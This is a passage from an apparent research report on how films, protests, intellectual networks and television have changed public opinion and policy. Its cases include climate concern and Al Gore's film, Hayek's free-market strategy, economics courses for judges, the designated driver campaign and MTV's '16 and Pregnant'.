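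The ranking is less secure than it sounds. It rests on nine years of quarterly data, and 36 quarters are few for testing so many possible causes. Brulle and his colleagues report in a footnote that every other factor became statistically insignificant when they added the previous quarter's level of concern to the equation. They give reasons for leaving it out, mainly that it can wrongly absorb the effects of other variables, but a result that depends on this choice deserves some caution. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because members of Congress may talk about the climate more when their voters are already worried.

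Later polls are somewhat at odds with the finding on weather. Gallup reports that in 2012, 2016 and 2017, the three years when a solid majority of Americans noticed an unusually warm winter, the share worrying a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before. Three winters are not much evidence, and two of them fell around a presidential election. But nearly everyone experiences a mild winter, unlike a hurricane, so it might well affect the national average even though local disasters don't.

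In *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a release from Ohio State University, Jenkins tells climate scientists to rethink their strategy. Many of them assume that educating people will make them see the threat and demand action, but he found no sign of this. His study suggests that a scientist with limited time might reach more people by persuading a senator, especially one from the more sceptical party, than by writing another article for the public. It doesn't show that information is useless. Hardly anyone reads scientific papers, so they could not have changed average concern directly, and the politicians who warned about the climate had learned of the problem from scientists.

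### *An Inconvenient Truth*

The clearest exception to Jenkins's advice is *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary released in May 2006 in which former vice president Al Gore explained global warming with slides. It won two Academy Awards, and Gore shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize. In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins conclude that most advocacy groups' efforts had little effect on opinion, but that the film "strongly, though briefly" raised concern over the following year.

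Some of that rise would have happened without the film. The index began climbing in the first quarter of 2006, before the film came out. The economy was growing, Republicans were casting fewer anti-environmental votes, and the prominent Republican senator John McCain was working with Democrats on climate legislation.

Americans' beliefs about the climate hardly changed after *An Inconvenient Truth*. Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) cites Gallup polls in which 58 per cent of Americans thought human activity was the main cause of warming in 2006, before the film, and again in 2008. The share who expected warming to seriously threaten their way of life rose from 35 to 40 per cent, then fell to 36 per cent by 2014. The film therefore seems to have made people more worried for a while without much changing their beliefs.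 *The Day After* had a similar effect.

The direct audience for Gore's film was also small. Discover's *An Abrupt Change on Climate Change* reports that it made $24 million in America, which means fewer than four million tickets at the prices of the time. At least twenty times as many people watched *The Day After* on a single evening. If Gore's film changed the national average, it must have done so mostly through news coverage, which was as much about Gore as about the climate.

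### How the issue became partisan

In 2026, 6 per cent of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change, the lowest figure so far. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 68 per cent of Democrats and about a fifth of Republicans thought climate change was harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit.

The parties used to be closer. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* reports that Ronald Reagan praised the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and that the Senate approved the 1992 United Nations climate convention without a roll-call vote. It attributes the split to two alliances. Environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Democrats in Congress, above all Gore, who had held hearings on the climate since the early 1980s. From about 1990, fossil fuel companies allied with conservative think tanks, which published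 reports casting doubt on the science. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an unpopular tax on energy, and Republicans won the House of Representatives the following year.

The debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit emissions, was a test of direct persuasion. The Clinton administration ran a media campaign for the treaty, and conservative think tanks responded with their own. Most of the coverage agreed with mainstream science. Surveys before and after the campaigns found that people had become more aware of the issue. Overall support for action had not changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

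Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *Climate Change Denial and Political Polarization*, begin their account earlier, with Reagan's decision to put opponents of regulation in charge of environmental agencies. That decision is compatible with his support for the ozone treaty, since a president can oppose domestic regulation and still sign an international agreement. But their account makes the split look less like the result of avoidable choices by environmentalists.

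In a 2012 column, the newspaper columnist David Brooks blamed Gore, arguing that the film had tied global warming to a highly partisan figure. Legal Planet's *Really, David Brooks?* (2012) replies that this excuses Republicans for their own attacks on science. Two years later, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power and often criticises other environmentalists, made a similar case, citing polling data in which the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried at least a fair amount about global warming grew from 24 to 35 points between 2006 and 2008. It also quoted Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University, who said that the film engaged some people but put off at least as many because they already disliked Gore. Robert Brulle and Aaron McCright, who study the politics of climate change, said that no reputable researcher would claim that Gore contributed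 to the partisanship.

The timing counts against making Gore the main cause. Gallup's question about whether humans are mostly responsible for warming gives a long series of party gaps:

| Year | Gap between Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 20 points |
| 2006 | 36 points |
| 2008 | 41 points |
| 2026 | 62 points |

The partisan gap on this question grew by about three points a year in the five years before the film and by two and a half a year in the two years after it, so polarisation did not speed up. The gap in worry widened sharply in those two years, which fits the idea that the film affected feelings more than beliefs. But Republican leaders were also attacking climate policy from 2007, which may have contributed to the widening.

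Research on who appeared in the news provides better evidence for Gore's influence. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, built measures of climate scepticism from nearly 200 polls and compared them with the party messages in news coverage. Messages from Democrats were associated with more scepticism among Republicans. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more sceptical views. People seem to move away from the views of leaders they dislike, as well as towards the views of leaders they trust.

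The Conversation's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, also by Merkley and Stecula, reports that Gore featured in 57 per cent of Fox News stories about climate change in 2007, while Senator Jim Inhofe, a leading Republican denier, featured in 1 per cent. Their Breakthrough Institute article, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, adds that fewer than 20 per cent of Republican messages in the news during George W. Bush's presidency cast doubt on the science. Republican voters were hearing a clear message from Democrats and an unclear one from their own party.

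This evidence is limited too, because it covers large newspapers, the main television networks and Fox News but not talk radio, where conservatives could hear a good deal more scepticism. It also does little to explain why Fox gave Gore so much airtime, and his critics may just have found him a convenient target. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, likewise finds that conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what political leaders say, but those leaders could be from either party.

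Gore probably made the partisan split somewhat worse without causing it. The split was well under way by 2006, and companies and politicians had strong reasons to widen it regardless of who narrated the film. Avoiding the damage would have required a second messenger whom Republicans trusted. AI Impacts argues that environmentalists never seriously looked for a Republican ally of Gore's stature, though nobody can tell whether such an ally would have kept his party's support.

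Average concern rose despite polarisation. Between 2009–2016 and 2017–2026, the average share of people who told Gallup they worried a great deal rose from 49 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 29 to 45 per cent among independents, but fell from 15 to 11 per cent among Republicans. Polarisation also makes policy less stable, since each change of government can undo the last one's work. According to Insurance Journal, nearly half of Republicans and Republican-leaning Americans under 30 say the country is doing too little about the climate, compared with 21 per cent of those over 50. If the younger group keeps this view, the partisan gap could gradually narrow as they replace older cohorts.

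### The school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, began sitting outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. She had no organisation or party behind her. Students elsewhere copied her, under the name Fridays for Future, and by September 2019 organisers counted millions of participants in a single week. The strikes spread much as Granovetter's model would suggest, starting with one person willing to act alone (a threshold of zero), but other young people had protested alone before and nobody had followed them. Thunberg also started after an exceptionally hot European summer and a few weeks before a United Nations report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming.

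Germany had some of the largest strikes, and its Green Party doubled its vote share to about 20 per cent in the European election of May 2019. It is hard to tell from national figures whether the strikes helped, because places with big strikes probably had more Green voters to begin with. In *The Power of Youth*, Fabel and colleagues compared localities. They gathered information on almost 4,000 protests and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each area had travelled to them. The Greens later gained more votes where participation was stronger, even after several corrections for existing differences between areas.

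Most of the strikers were too young to vote, so the strikes must have influenced other people's votes. Fabel and colleagues found signs that children influenced their parents, that Green politicians posted more about the climate and that local newspapers covered the environment more. The study provides unusually good evidence that a protest movement changed voting. Like the study of rain on Earth Day, though, it does not measure effects that were the same in every area. Votes for a party also don't measure concern directly, since people who were already worried may have changed only how they voted.

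Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience in Germany*, measured concern directly, using a large German survey conducted throughout the year. Whether someone was interviewed just before or just after a protest was close to random. Among some 24,500 respondents, concern about climate change was on average 1.2 percentage points higher in the days after a protest. They found no group, on the left or the right, whose concern clearly fell. The effect is small, and a comparison of a few days cannot show whether it lasted or whether many protests had a larger combined effect.

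### Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in October 2018, planned instead for large numbers of ordinary people to get arrested, so that the government could neither ignore them nor easily punish them. Its founders often cited the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that no government had survived a challenge by 3.5 per cent of its population. Chenoweth's cases were mostly attempts to topple governments or expel occupiers, so the figure is a poor guide to changing climate policy in a democracy.

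In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion activists blocked Waterloo Bridge and other places in central London for eleven days, and the police made more than a thousand arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. In June Britain wrote a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law, though Extinction Rebellion had demanded 2025. Two weeks before the group's launch, the government had asked its advisers to examine a tougher target, so the move towards that law began before the protests. The protesters more plausibly influenced the emergency declaration, which was not binding.

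Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-scale disruptive activism strengthened environmental attitudes in the United Kingdom*, conclude that the April protests strengthened environmental attitudes. The effect of the protests is hard to separate from that of other events that month. The BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change while the roads were blocked, and Thunberg addressed members of Parliament a few days later. Nearly everyone in Britain could have encountered all three.

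The disruption itself was unpopular. In October 2019 angry commuters dragged an activist off the roof of a London underground train, and at the end of 2022 the group announced that it would move away from public disruption for a time. But people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. In Brehm and Gruhl's German data, concern did not fall after confrontational protests either. Ostarek and colleagues interviewed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a similar British group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The radicals may have made the moderates look more reasonable, but other news between the interviews could also explain the rise.

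### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group. Some participants read that nearly all climate scientists agree, some wrote about how climate change would affect their own region, and some wrote a letter for a child to read in the future. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and support for climate policy, and said whether they would share a message about the climate on social media. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching pages of numbers.

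| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to home | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Letter to a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

Several interventions reduced tree planting, perhaps because people had already spent time and effort on the intervention. The benefits were largely limited to people who were not already sceptical. Frightening messages had their largest effect on the easiest action, pressing a share button, and did not increase tree planting, which took work.

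A shift of two or three per cent after a few minutes of reading or writing is worthwhile if millions of people can get the same message. But the participants paid attention because they had agreed to take part, and they answered immediately afterwards. Outside an experiment, most people would scroll past the message, and those who didn't would soon hear from politicians who disagreed with it.

In a follow-up study, Goldwert and colleagues (2025) tested 17 interventions meant to increase advocacy, such as contacting politicians or donating, on more than 31,000 Americans. The most effective one stressed how much people can achieve together and how good it feels to act, and it raised advocacy by up to ten percentage points. This effect was much larger than that of any earlier intervention on belief or policy support. The result is consistent with Fiske's finding that antinuclear activists believe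 they can make a difference.

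## The spread of free-market ideas after 1947

Most campaigners in the earlier cases tried to reach the public directly, through books, films, marches or advertisements. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought political movements should concentrate on a much smaller audience. In the 1940s he and a few allies set out to revive support for free markets and limited government, when many educated people in Britain and America expected governments to plan more of the economy. They were not warning of a global catastrophe, although Hayek thought socialism threatened civilisation. Their case is useful because they planned to change the intellectual climate over decades, wrote down how they would do it, and later saw governments adopt many of their policies.

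### Hayek's argument

In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Hayek began with the success of his socialist opponents. He argued that theorists, never workers, invented socialism, and that intellectuals then worked for a long time to persuade workers to adopt it. In every country that moved towards socialism, he wrote, its ideals had governed the thinking of the more active intellectuals for years before they had much influence on policy. He thought Germany had reached this stage by the end of the nineteenth century, and England and France by about the First World War.

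Hayek used "intellectuals" to mean "secondhand dealers in ideas", who pass on what others have thought. They include journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists, cartoonists and broadcasters, as well as scientists and doctors when they talk about subjects outside their own fields. They must be able to talk about many subjects and hear of new ideas before their audience does, but they don't need special knowledge or great intelligence. Since nobody is an expert on everything, they largely decide which facts and opinions reach everyone else, including experts. Their employers have limited control over them. Even at a newspaper with a conservative owner, the staff follow their own convictions wherever they have discretion.

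Intellectuals cannot judge most proposals on the details, so they ask whether a proposal fits their general picture of the world. Hayek thought this was why abstract and even vague ideas have so much influence. For example, engineers had achieved a great deal by planning, so planning a whole society seemed modern. A businessman might correctly predict that a particular scheme would fail, but he would lose the argument unless somebody refuted the general idea behind it.

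Politicians come last in this sequence. By the time a question reaches voters, intellectuals have already shaped what most voters consider reasonable. Hayek wrote that once the more active intellectuals hold a set of beliefs, general acceptance of those beliefs is "almost automatic and irresistible".

Hayek gave no exact timetable, but his account implies a generation or more, because somebody has to develop the philosophy, intellectuals have to take it up, and their students and readers have to carry it into public life. He also saw a conflict between short-term and long-term influence. An economist who advises ministers has to seem practical, and speculating about a very different society loses him their respect, but it attracts intellectuals. Hayek therefore wanted a "liberal Utopia" and people willing to work for it even if they had little chance of seeing it. He used "liberal" in the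 older sense, for a supporter of free markets and individual liberty.

Hayek offers little evidence for this theory. He discusses no idea that intellectuals adopted and the public then rejected, and without such cases it is hard to tell how reliable the process is. Socialist ideas may also have preceded socialist policies because both were responses to industrial poverty. Research on climate change supports him in one respect. Brulle and his colleagues found that Americans' concern followed prominent people much more than scientific papers, but those people were politicians, whom Hayek expected to follow opinion.

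### Societies, institutes and donors

An earlier attempt had failed. In 1938, according to Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, 26 scholars met to discuss a book by the journalist Walter Lippmann. They wanted a middle course between socialism and nineteenth-century laissez-faire, under which governments had interfered little in the economy. One of them called this middle course "neoliberalism". They started an organisation, but the Second World War interrupted its work.

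In 1944 Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom*, which argued that economic planning endangers freedom. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1999) reports that the Book-of-the-Month Club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version. In 1945 British voters elected a Labour government that wanted to do much of what the book condemned, and many academics turned against Hayek. The election was an unfair test of the book because the club's readers were mostly American, but these events gave Hayek little reason to rely on best sellers to spread his ideas.

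In 1947 Hayek brought together sympathetic scholars and journalists at Mont Pèlerin, a Swiss village, where they founded the Mont Pelerin Society. The society gave scattered people a place to develop their ideas, and he used it to persuade thinkers and donors to adopt his strategy.

In Britain, the businessman Antony Fisher founded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in 1955. Fisher had considered going into politics, but by his own account Hayek told him to reach intellectuals instead. The institute still publishes Hayek's essay, in an edition (IEA, 2016) that includes *The Road to Serfdom* in cartoons. Free-market think tanks remained rare for years. The economist Milton Friedman recalls in Reason's *Where Are We on the Road to Liberty?* that the president of the Heritage Foundation, a large American think tank, could name only four such groups from three decades earlier.

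Donors also paid for university posts. Hayek arranged for the Volker Fund to bring Aaron Director to the University of Chicago, where he helped found law and economics, the use of economic analysis to assess legal rules. Much later, the John M. Olin Foundation funded law and economics programmes at elite law schools. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, or over $9 million in 2017 dollars. According to Muehlhauser's summary of Steven Teles's history of the conservative legal movement, Teles found that such donors accepted distant, hard-to-measure goals if they trusted the person in charge.

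Friedman became the movement's best-known populariser. He published *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962. No major American newspaper or news magazine reviewed it, but it had sold 400,000 copies by 1982, according to Law & Liberty's *Capitalism and Freedom*. He began a column for *Newsweek* in 1966. In 1980 he and his wife, Rose, published *Free to Choose*, which accompanied a television series, and every major publication reviewed it. Friedman took the contrast in reviews as evidence that the intellectual climate had changed, but it is weak evidence because he had also won a Nobel Prize and become famous by then.

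### The crisis of the 1970s

In the 1970s several economies suffered high inflation and high unemployment at once, and the postwar system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. Many people blamed Keynesian economics, which taught that governments could limit unemployment by managing total spending. Economists trained at the University of Chicago remade Chile's economy under a military dictatorship. In 1979 President Carter, a Democrat, appointed Paul Volcker to run the US central bank, where he fought inflation with very high interest rates. Britain elected Margaret Thatcher that year, and the United States elected Ronald Reagan in 1980.

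Friedman explained these events in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, in a passage reproduced in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). He wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should develop alternatives and keep them alive until politicians needed them.

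In *The Tide in the Affairs of Men*, Friedman and Friedman (1989) made this into a general theory, in which intellectual opinion changes first, partly in response to circumstances. The new ideas then spread to the public, whose pressure eventually changes policy, usually during a crisis. Their best example is socialist. In 1928 Norman Thomas, the Socialist candidate for president, was popular on American campuses but won less than 1 per cent of the vote. The Great Depression followed, and by 1980, on the Friedmans' count, almost every economic proposal in his platform had become law.

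The delay between ideas and policy varies a great deal in the Friedmans' account. Milton Friedman told the Academy of Achievement that policy follows opinion by about 20 years, but Britain repealed its tariffs on grain 70 years after Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. This makes the theory hard to refute, because somebody has nearly always argued for a policy long before a government adopts it, and a crisis usually occurs in between. Japan, which the Friedmans' essay also discusses, is an awkward case for the theory. Its new rulers after 1867 had no commitment to free markets, but they copied many of Britain's policies because Britain had the world's dominant economy. A government that can copy a successful country may not need decades of intellectual preparation at home.

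Friedman himself later wrote, in a text published by the Dallas Fed, that opinion around the world had changed largely because the Soviet Union collapsed.

The economic crisis probably explains most of the timing of the 1970s reforms, and the free-market network explains some of their content. Inflation and unemployment would have damaged almost any government, and voters would have wanted something different. But inflation did not force governments to sell state-owned companies, and someone had to have worked out the case for selling them. The 2008 financial crisis is a rough comparison. Many people blamed neoliberalism for that crisis, but Muehlhauser notes that no rival system was ready to replace neoliberalism, and it stayed influential.

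Muehlhauser thinks the usual story leaves out the most important cause, which is that big companies and wealthy people tend to benefit from free-market policies and have paid to promote them aggressively since the 1970s. He also notes that the historian Daniel Stedman Jones emphasises luck. If Muehlhauser is right about business, the same strategy would probably do less to raise public concern about catastrophic risk, because few companies would profit from greater concern about pandemics or nuclear war.

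### Whether voters changed their minds

Thatcher wanted to change what people valued as well as what the government did. In *Second-Hand Dealers in Ideas*, Desai considers this ambition the most distinctive part of her politics, even if her record fell short of it.

Surveys during Margaret Thatcher's time in office found little sign that the public had adopted her free-market views. *Losing the discursive battle but winning the ideological war* (Farrall, Gray and colleagues, 2022) reviews this research. Surveys in Manchester in the early 1980s found that people wanted higher public spending and taxes. In 1988 the political scientist Ivor Crewe concluded that the electorate had not become Thatcherite and had moved the other way on some questions. Thatcher's party won three elections with 42 to 44 per cent of the vote, so she could change policy without persuading a majority.

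She seems to have had more influence on her opponents. The Labour Party moved to the right over a long period, partly in response to her victories. John Curtice, another political scientist, argued that the wider change in public values came only under Tony Blair, the Labour leader who became prime minister in 1997.

Later researchers questioned the early surveys. People who told pollsters in 1987 that they opposed further privatisation may have approved of earlier sales and thought the government had sold enough. The surveys also left out children, who may have been the most affected. Someone born in 1979 could not appear in a survey of adults until 1997. When Farrall and colleagues surveyed 5,781 people in 2019, they found that younger generations held many Thatcherite values, though they were also keen to say that Thatcher's governments had gone too far. Perhaps they didn't associate these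 values with her because the values had become normal by the time they were growing up.

These views could also reflect their age, but the explanation from upbringing fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults seldom change their views permanently. If that explanation is right, British policy changed first and public values followed as younger generations replaced older ones. British free-market campaigners would have needed to persuade a fairly small number of politicians, officials and journalists, as Hayek advised. Public agreement would have been more a result of their success than its cause, whereas the Friedmans expected public opinion to push governments to act.

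### Economics lessons for judges

The best causal evidence on any part of this effort comes from *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), a study of economics courses for US federal judges. Henry Manne, a law professor and early advocate of law and economics, ran the courses from 1976. He raised the first money by asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing how economics applied to antitrust law, and all eleven paid. The organisers paid for judges and their families to stay at a beachside hotel, while the judges took about two weeks of demanding lessons. By 1990, forty per cent of federal judges had attended.

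Judges who choose to study economics may differ from those who don't, so Ash and colleagues compared judges who all attended, but in different years. The organisers accepted applicants in the order they applied and had more applicants than places until the late 1980s, so the year in which a judge attended was partly a matter of chance. In simplified form, they estimated

$$Y_{ijct} = \alpha_j + \alpha_{ct} + \gamma Z_{jt} + e_{ijct}$$

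where $Y$ is what judge $j$ did in case $i$, in court $c$ and year $t$. The term $\alpha_j$ allows for each judge's usual behaviour, and $\alpha_{ct}$ for anything that affected the whole court that year. $Z$ is 1 after the judge has taken the course and 0 before, so $\gamma$ measures how much the judge changed compared with colleagues. Courts mostly assign cases to judges at random, so a change should not simply reflect different cases.

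Researchers measured economic language in about 200,000 appeal court cases, using software that scores how close an opinion's wording is to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". They also studied about a million criminal sentences.

| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | About 0.3 standard deviations at first, fading later |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 to 17 percentage points more often |
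| Prison sentences after conviction | 6 percentage points more often |
| Length of sentences | About 20% longer |

The effect on prison sentences was smaller for drug crimes and not statistically significant. This fits the teaching, because Friedman, one of the lecturers, usually began by arguing for legalising recreational drugs.

These effects are very large for a two-week course, and some may be overestimates. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies were already following a different trend in the three years before the course. Some judges may have enrolled because they were already becoming more conservative. The trend disappears under some alternative methods, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot rule out this explanation. The results on language and agency votes also disappear when the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and years. The design measures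 only the first few years after the course and provides no information about judges who never attended. Organisers also stayed in touch with the judges, so later events and new contacts may have contributed to the effects.

Ash and colleagues estimate roughly how much the courses mattered nationally. They take a cautious figure of 5 percentage points for the effect on conservative votes in economic cases and multiply it by the 40 per cent of appeal judges who attended:

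$$0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$$

Conservative voting rose by about 20 percentage points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the courses might account for a tenth of the rise. The share would be smaller if the rise covers all kinds of cases, because the courses had no clear effect outside economic cases. It would be larger if the judges' rulings influenced other rulings as precedents. An early draft of *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2017) reported that judges also picked up economic language from colleagues who had taken the course, but the accepted version found little evidence of this. This matters for Hayek's theory, which relies on converts passing ideas to people who never studied them.

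The courses do support his view of how to persuade generalists. Manne's lecturers mostly taught a general way of thinking and left the judges to apply it, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, praised the instruction. Persuading judges was also unusually efficient, because a judge who changes his mind can quickly change the law.

### Similar efforts that failed

The same movement also had less-remembered failures. The first public-interest law firms that conservatives funded achieved little. Each served a region and depended on local businesses, which abandoned free-market principles whenever government favours suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised almost the whole effort in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He recommended that conservatives rely less on business, compete in the universities and organise around issues. Several foundations moved their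 money accordingly, and later firms won cases before the Supreme Court. The donors' willingness to drop a failing plan may have mattered as much as their patience.

Socialists had disappointments too. In 1885 young economists who had studied in Germany founded the American Economic Association, partly to spread socialist ideas. It soon adopted a policy of taking no position on practical economic questions.

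Muehlhauser also looked at cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both won a good deal of media attention before they had done much scientific work, and they were dismissive of the established scientists closest to their subjects, who then worked to exclude them. Only about 250 people were cryonically preserved in the half-century to 2017, and the US government's nanotechnology programme favoured more conventional chemistry. Muehlhauser is unsure how much the advocates' approach mattered, since both fields may have struggled simply because their central claims were doubtful. Law and economics had an easier start because it applied mainstream economics to legal questions that few people had studied that way.

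## Changing social norms through television, radio and news

Hayek counted broadcasters among the "secondhand dealers in ideas" whom a movement should persuade. In 1988 a group at Harvard's School of Public Health tried to persuade the writers of American television series, though with a much narrower aim than Hayek's. It wanted friends who went out drinking to choose a designated driver, who would stay sober and drive the others home.

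### The designated driver

The campaign began after Dennis Kauff, a Boston television reporter, died in a drunk-driving accident. The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Alcohol Project* (1988) recounts that Jay Winsten, who directed the school's Center for Health Communication, then began holding lunches where journalists, judges, lawyers and scientists discussed the problem. In 1986 the lunches led to one of the first designated driver schemes in the country, sponsored by a Boston television station and more than 200 restaurants.

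Winsten then took the idea, which came from Scandinavia, to Hollywood. According to the Harvard Center for Health Communication's *Harvard Alcohol Project*, his staff spent 25 working weeks there and met 250 influential people one at a time. Grant Tinker, a former chairman of NBC, helped them get these meetings. They asked writers for only a line or two of dialogue and left them free to refuse. Over four years, more than 160 prime-time programmes, including *Cheers*, *Dallas* and *L.A. Law*, mentioned drink-driving, often with a reference to designated drivers. The three main networks also donated airtime for advertisements with the same message, worth over $100 million a year by industry estimates.

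The organisers expected dialogue to influence viewers differently from advertisements. When a popular character hands over the car keys without fuss, viewers see how to do it and get the impression that people like them do it. Winsten told the Crimson that such dialogue might reach people who ignored public service advertisements.

The Harvard Crimson's *Designated Driving Comes to Prime Time* (1988) reported that in a 1987 poll, before the national campaign, about 91 per cent of Americans supported the idea of a designated driver and 78 per cent were willing to take a turn. The campaign therefore didn't have to persuade most people that the idea was good. Like the nuclear freeze, it offered them a simple way to act on a view they already held.

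The practice spread quickly. By 1991, 37 per cent of Americans, and 52 per cent of those under 30, told the Roper Poll that they had served as a designated driver. The term entered a Random House dictionary the same year. Better evidence comes from a national survey in which researchers stopped drivers on weekend nights and asked them to take a confidential breath test, and about 95 per cent agreed.

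| Drivers stopped on weekend nights | 1986 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Had alcohol in their blood | 25.9% | 16.9% |
| Called themselves designated drivers | 5% | 24.7% |

Some of the rise in the second row may have come from people learning a name for something they already did. The breath tests don't have this problem, and they also showed that most designated drivers were doing what they had promised. In 1996 two-thirds had drunk nothing, and 95 per cent were below a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent.

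### Laws, MADD and road deaths

Alcohol-related road deaths fell by 25 per cent between 1988 and 1992, from 23,641 to 17,699. Other road deaths fell by only 5 per cent, so safer cars or less driving can't explain most of the difference. If alcohol-related deaths had also fallen by 5 per cent, there would have been

$$23{,}641 \times 0.95 \approx 22{,}460$$

of them in 1992, about 4,760 more than there were. Those 4,760 deaths are roughly what everything that reduced drink-driving has to explain between it, and the campaign was only one of several such things.

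Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), an advocacy group founded in 1980, had already stirred public anger about drunk driving and won tougher laws. Its publicity peaked around 1984, and most of the increases in the minimum drinking age came between 1984 and 1987. Deaths then stopped falling for a few years and began to fall again after 1988. MADD's early publicity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the second fall. Changes in the law are harder to rule out, because states were still passing new laws and police were enforcing them more strictly during the television campaign.

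Surveys of high-school seniors have the same difficulty. Patrick O'Malley and Lloyd Johnston, who analysed them, thought drink-driving among seniors fell between 1984 and 1997 largely because young people had come to disapprove of it. They named MADD, the higher drinking age and the designated driver campaign as likely reasons for the disapproval, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

Deaths levelled off at about 17,000 a year after 1992. The Harvard Center for Health Communication's explanation is that social drinkers had changed their habits but problem drinkers had not. If so, the campaign mostly reached people who were easier to persuade, and perhaps less dangerous on the road, than the drivers it missed.

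The campaign probably deserves much of the credit for making designated drivers common, since laws against drunk driving don't specify another way to get home from a bar. Stricter laws share that credit, though, because they gave people a stronger reason to look for one. The campaign probably also saved lives, but no available figure shows how many. Most of the favourable evidence comes from Harvard's own account, which includes part of a business-school case study co-written by a professor at its public health school. The case study acknowledges that there was no control group. The networks reached the whole country at once, so nobody could compare places that saw the programmes with places that didn't.

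### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazilian television offers a better comparison because Globo, the network that dominated the production of soap operas (*novelas*), reached different parts of the country in different years. The families in its *novelas* were much smaller than real Brazilian families. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used the differences in when Globo arrived to estimate whether the programmes affected how many children women had. An earlier version of the study used census data from 1970 to 1991.

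Women in areas that Globo covered had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and late childbearing years. The age pattern suggests that viewers were deciding to stop after a certain number of children more than they were delaying their first.

La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the result arose because Globo expanded first into places where birth rates were about to fall anyway. They also considered whether television of any kind might reduce births, for instance by advertising consumer goods or giving couples something else to do in the evening. To separate the effect of the *novelas* from that of television in general, they examined the content of the *novelas* and the names that parents gave their children, since taking names from the *novelas* would suggest that parents were paying attention to the characters. They concluded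 that the *novelas* had an influence beyond that of television in general.

This is good evidence that fiction can change a decision as personal as how many children to have. It is weaker evidence that campaigns work, because a commercial network can show small families for reasons unrelated to population. To have the same effect, a campaigner would also need a popular programme that people watched for years.

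### *16 and Pregnant*

In June 2009 MTV, an American channel with a young audience, began broadcasting *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that follows teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, concluded that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent over the following 18 months, which would be about a quarter of the national decline, although some people worried that it made teenage pregnancy glamorous. They had first announced a higher estimate of 5.7 per cent, or a third of the decline (Medical Xpress, 2014).

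The whole country got the series at the same time, so they had to find another source of comparison. They looked at 205 local television markets over 24 quarters and asked whether births fell faster where more young people had been watching MTV in the year before the series began. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\ln(B_{jt}) = \beta\,(M_j \times \text{Post}_t) + \text{controls} + \text{market} + \text{quarter} + e_{jt}$$

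where $B_{jt}$ is the teenage birth rate in market $j$ and quarter $t$, and $M_j$ is MTV's earlier rating there. $\text{Post}_t$ is 0 before the series began and 1 afterwards, so $\beta$ measures how much more births fell where MTV was more popular. They used the earlier ratings because the audience for the series itself might depend on how much local teenagers already thought about pregnancy.

This only works if births in the two kinds of market would have followed parallel trends without the series. Suppose births had been falling by 6 per cent a year in markets with many MTV viewers and by 3 per cent a year in the others, for reasons unrelated to television. Comparing 2008 with 2010 would then seem to show that *16 and Pregnant* had reduced births, but the same gap would appear between 2004 and 2006, before the series began.

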